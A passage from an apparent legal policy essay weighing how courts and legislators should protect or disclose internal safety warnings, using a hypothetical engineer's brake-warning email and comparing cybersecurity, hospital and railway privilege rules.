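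Under a qualified privilege, a judge would read the email and decide whether the cyclist needed it. The Sedona Conference, a research group of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed a version for cybersecurity. According to Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019), it would protect opinions and assessments about a threat unless the other side had a substantial need for them and could not get them elsewhere. The engineer's email would probably lose its protection under this test, because nothing else shows as clearly what her manager knew. The judge would also weigh one injured man's obvious need against a small and uncertain effect on what other engineers write. Specific, accurate warnings, which worry a company's lawyers most, would therefore get the least protection. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better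 than no privilege at all".

The obvious model for a use restriction is Rule 407. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule doesn't cover the engineer's email because it applies only to measures taken after the harm. If legislators wrote a similar rule for dissent records, the cyclist's lawyers could read the email, question the engineer about it and use it to find the test results. The jury would not normally hear it, but if the manager testified that nobody had complained about the brakes, the lawyers could read him the email in court.

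The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) gives two reasons for excluding evidence of repairs made after an accident. Exclusion encourages companies to make repairs, and a repair is weak evidence of negligence because careful people also try to prevent a repeat of accidents that were not their fault. Engineers may need similar encouragement to write warnings, but a warning that a company ignored before a crash is strong evidence of negligence. Keeping it from the jury would hurt the cyclist's case much more than keeping out evidence of a repair.

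Confidential reporting sends the warning to another person, who might have the power to delay the release. Protecting the dissenter addresses the engineer's fear of losing her job. Both designs preserve the cyclist's access to evidence, but they give the company's lawyers no reason to stop discouraging such emails.

### Protect the investigation and hand over the evidence

Schwarcz and colleagues, who found that lawyers were keeping reports on cyberattacks from being written down, propose protecting a company's investigation of an attack but requiring the company to disclose what happened. They built on two earlier proposals for a cybersecurity privilege, one by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and one by the Sedona Conference. They think each would protect too much in one respect and too little in another.

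Both proposals would cover work done both before and after an attack. Since the interviews showed little distortion in the earlier work, a privilege for it would deny evidence to injured people and regulators for little benefit. The Sedona Conference itself called it a "contestable assumption" that the risk of disclosure discourages good security. A company might also bring consultants into routine tasks, such as automated scans for weaknesses, just to hide the results. Worse, it might put off those tasks until it could afford a consultant.

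Under the Sedona proposal, a company would still generally lose the privilege if it showed its report to an insurer, an auditor or a business partner. The proposal makes an exception for criminal investigators, but companies already tell them orally most of what they need to know. Two federal laws, from 2015 and 2022, encourage companies to share information with the government about attacks. Schwarcz and colleagues object that these laws assume the company has already written a useful report.

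Their own proposal has four parts:

1. **A privilege that starts with the attack.** It would cover the company's response, including messages among its own technical staff, whether or not a lawyer took part. It would not cover anything written before the attack.
2. **No loss of privilege through sharing.** The company could show its report to insurers, regulators, auditors and partners and still withhold it from a plaintiff. An insurer could then demand a full report before paying a claim.
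3. **A rule modelled on Rule 407.** Plaintiffs could not use the company's response to show that its earlier security was inadequate. Legislators could adopt this rule instead of the privilege or alongside it. The privilege would cover recommendations that the company never carried out, while the evidence rule would cover facts, such as the company's decision to require stronger logins after the attack.
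4. **Compulsory disclosure.** At a minimum, every company that suffered a severe attack would have to report what the 2022 law requires from critical infrastructure, including the weaknesses that the attackers exploited and the defences in place.

Schwarcz and colleagues see a problem with relying on such reports, because the company decides what to collect and nobody can later recover data it never gathered. They therefore suggest a more ambitious version, in which a separate process would preserve server logs, disk copies and other raw evidence that plaintiffs could obtain in discovery. Outside firms could run the process, and software could turn some of the data into basic reports for lawyers who lack the expertise to read it raw. The payment card industry already requires certified investigators to examine breaches of card data.

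Milch, a former general counsel of the telephone company Verizon, had proposed a different plan two years earlier. Modelled on the 2005 hospital law, it would give a company the privilege only if the company promptly sent its analysis to a private safety organisation. Plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying logs. Milch argues that the public should get shared lessons in return for losing evidence, and that companies need a firm incentive to share. Two years into the programme created by the 2015 law, only nine organisations outside the federal government were sharing information through its automated network. Milch's plan does more to spread lessons than the later proposal, but less for the injured person, because the later proposal makes evidence compulsory.

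The plan by Schwarcz and colleagues would give the cyclist the car's sensor data but keep the carmaker's analysis of the crash private. The engineer's email would remain open to discovery because she wrote it before anyone was hurt. Legislators could extend the plan to protect earlier warnings like hers, but there would be no substitute for the evidence this hid. Sensor data can show when the brakes responded, but not whether the manager knew they responded late.

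### Public reports of serious harm, private reports of near misses

*To Err Is Human* bases the choice of which reports to protect on how badly someone was hurt. Some of its authors wanted to protect all reports, because fear of lawsuits discouraged people from admitting errors. Others thought the public had a right to know and that liability was a legitimate way to hold people responsible.

The Institute of Medicine proposed two separate reporting systems. In the first, hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to the state, which would investigate and publish its findings. Courts could obtain information about these errors. In the second, hospitals and their staff could voluntarily report near misses and minor harm, and Congress would protect those reports from discovery. The Institute wanted different organisations to run the two systems, because it is hard for one system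 to punish failures and also encourage people to admit them.

This compromise gives injured patients a claim to information and protects the far more numerous reports of events that hurt nobody. But it depends on hospitals obeying the duty to report. Colorado's compulsory system received 17 reports in its first two years, although it was receiving more than 1,000 about a decade later. Congress passed the protection in 2005 without creating the nationwide compulsory system, and the privilege it created can cover a hospital's analysis of a serious injury, as Marietta Jones discovered.

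A dissent record doesn't fit either system well. When the engineer wrote her email, nobody had been hurt, so it would have belonged with the protected near misses. After the crash, the same email became evidence about a serious injury. If the email stays protected, the cyclist gets an official account of the accident that omits the earlier warning. If protection ends with the first injury, a company's lawyers will advise staff as though there were no protection, because they worry mainly about warnings that come true.

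### How the railway regulator drafted a shield

In 2008 Congress required passenger railways, the largest freight railways and those with poor safety records to set up programmes to find and reduce risks. Each railway would have to list its hazards, and an injured person could use that list in court. *Study on use of certain reports and surveys*, a section of federal law passed that year, therefore required the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether keeping such records out of injury lawsuits was in the public interest, including the legal rights of people hurt in railway accidents.

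Another section, *Prohibition on public disclosure of railroad safety analysis records*, exempts the regulator's copies from public records requests but leaves the railway's own copies open to discovery.

The regulator hired the law firm Baker Botts, which concluded in 2011 that the safety benefits of a shield outweighed the interests of future plaintiffs. Trial lawyers and some unions accused the firm of bias, partly because it had begun representing a major railway in the 1800s. The regulator found no conflict of interest at the time of the study. A more serious weakness is that the firm relied on legal analysis and 22 public comments, which can't show whether a shield makes railway staff more candid.

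The regulator issued a rule for passenger railways in 2016 and a nearly identical one for freight in 2020. The passenger rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers information that a railway collects solely to plan, run or evaluate its safety programme. In a lawsuit over injury, death or property damage, the other side can't obtain this information, show it to a jury or use it in any other way, such as having an expert witness rely on it. The regulator included property damage because an injured person might otherwise sue separately over a wrecked car to get the documents.

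The regulator's explanations of the freight rule show where it drew the line.

| Record | Can an injured person obtain it? |
|---|---|
| A report of an unsafe level crossing that another federal rule requires the railway to keep | Yes |
| A collection of those reports made only to look for patterns | No, but the individual reports stay open |
| An analysis of which hazards are most serious | No |
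| A list of possible remedies | No |
| Blueprints and contracts for a barrier that the railway then builds | Yes |
| Routine inspection reports | Generally yes |

The rule does not apply in civil or criminal cases that the government brings to enforce the law. But it overrides state laws that would give an injured person access to the protected records.

Trial lawyers objected that an injured person's case often depends on proving what the railway knew, especially if that person works for the railway. They also called the rule one-sided, since a railway could still question the worker about what he had known. The regulator answered that plaintiffs would be no worse off than if the safety programmes had never existed, because records that railways already kept would remain open to discovery. Without protection, it said, the programmes would gather plaintiffs' evidence for them, and railways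 would be reluctant to look for hazards.

"No worse off" is a sensible test for a new protection, but it is hard to apply to dissent. A track worker who would once have emailed his supervisor about a worn rail might now enter the warning in the programme's database. The regulator anticipated this and kept discoverable any type of information that railways were already collecting. But an informal warning is not a standard type of record, so an injured person might struggle to prove that the worker would have written it without the programme.

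The trial lawyers also pointed out that the FAA had created a similar safety programme without barring discovery. The railway regulator replied that Congress had given it more power than the FAA to protect information. That explains why the two agencies' rules differ, but not why railways would need more secrecy than aviation.

The regulator rejected several other ways to decide which records to protect. Some unions suggested that a judge should admit records if that would promote the highest degree of safety, but the regulator expected endless arguments over what that meant. It refused to protect only the official hazard form, because discussions with employees would be unprotected and a railway could hide unrelated facts by typing them into the form. It also rejected a transit association's request to drop the word "solely", because a railway could then protect any safety record by adding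 it to the programme. This last decision matters most for plaintiffs, because safety information usually has several uses.

Under a similar rule for carmakers, the cyclist could obtain the engineer's email because she wrote it to stop a release. He could not obtain the same sentences if she had entered them only in the company's protected safety database.

### Who holds the protection, and can the dissenter give it up?

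A company alone controls its attorney-client privilege. A rule for dissent records could divide that control. The company could refuse to give the email to the cyclist, but the engineer could always show it to a regulator. She could also use it in court if the company punished her for writing it or blamed her for the crash. The company would object that her lawsuit might put the email in a public court file, where the cyclist's lawyers could find it. A judge could seal the file, but then other drivers would learn nothing about the brakes.

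Letting her waive the protection completely would make it almost useless to the company. The cyclist's lawyers would ask her for permission to use the email, and her employer would go back to discouraging written warnings. Hospitals have a similar problem, because many state laws prevent a patient from forcing a peer reviewer to testify but let the reviewer volunteer. The Institute of Medicine noted that hospitals could forbid reviewers to volunteer in their bylaws. A limited waiver, for her own legal claims and for reports to regulators, would preserve most of the company's protection. But it would forbid her to tell an injured man that she had tried to prevent his injury, and many engineers would find that harder to accept than having a court read their email.

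The company's power to waive should also be limited. If it shows the jury one email to prove that it took warnings seriously, it should have to produce its other warnings about the same hazard. Courts sometimes apply this principle when a company discloses part of an investigation, though the cases Troutman Pepper describes reach different results. But a careful company might then withhold evidence in its favour because its lawyers could not be sure what else they would have to produce.

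### Can a judge separate facts from opinions?

Suppose the engineer wrote: "The car braked late in two wet tests. I suspect the radar. We should not release it." A judge could order the company to hand over the first sentence but let it withhold the rest. This would give the cyclist the test results while protecting the engineer's guess about the cause, which may be wrong.

Troutman Pepper warned that the Sedona proposal would cause new disputes over whether a statement was an opinion or a fact. Even the word "late" is partly a judgement, because it depends on how quickly the car should have braked. A judge could avoid separating opinion from fact by protecting the whole email and giving the cyclist the raw test data instead, as Schwarcz and colleagues propose for cyberattacks.

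Neither approach solves the main problem, which is that the engineer's opinion is also a fact about what the company knew. The jury may need to hear that she told her manager not to release the system, even if she was wrong about the radar. Legislators could require the company to keep a register of each warning, with the date, the hazard, the recipient and the decision. The cyclist could then prove notice without reading the engineer's words. But a company that fears proof of notice would fear the register almost as much as the email because, as in the toy model, its extra liability would come from proof of the warning rather than its wording.

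### What may officials see, and must the company keep it?

The railway rule is a good starting point because it lets regulators and prosecutors use records that an injured person can't. With the same access to dissent records, an official could order a repair or punish a company that had ignored a warning. The company might still discourage warnings, though, because a prosecution can be worse than a lawsuit. It could also gain an unfair advantage in court by telling the jury that the regulator had seen everything and taken no action, while refusing to show the jury the same records. A company that uses this defence should lose the protection.

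A company should have to preserve every record it wants to protect, so that officials can read the warnings. Yet some trusted reporting systems work partly because they return or destroy information. NASA returns the strip of a report that identifies the pilot, and the organisation that accredits American hospitals used to destroy the hospitals' analyses of serious events after extracting the data it needed. A preserved record may also outlast the law that protects it. This happened in Florida in 2004, when voters gave patients access to hospitals' records of past mistakes. Legislators could promise that any repeal would apply only to new records, but a later legislature, or the voters, could break that promise.

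### Should the protection lapse if nobody answers the warning?

A rule for dissent records could make protection of the engineer's email depend on the company answering it in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. Oregon's audit privilege has a similar condition, since a company loses the privilege if it ignores a violation. The engineer could not know in advance whether her manager would reply, but the company could make sure that he did, and the company decides whether to train its engineers to avoid writing warnings. The rule could therefore keep some pressure on the company to respond while leaving the protection certain enough to influence its behaviour.

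The manager could satisfy this rule by writing, "We have considered your concern and will proceed." To prevent that, legislators could require a reasonable response, such as a repair, more tests or a good explanation of why the engineer was wrong. But after the crash, a judge would have to decide whether the response had been reasonable. That is close to the negligence question the jury must answer, and the cyclist would have to argue it before his lawyers had read the warning.
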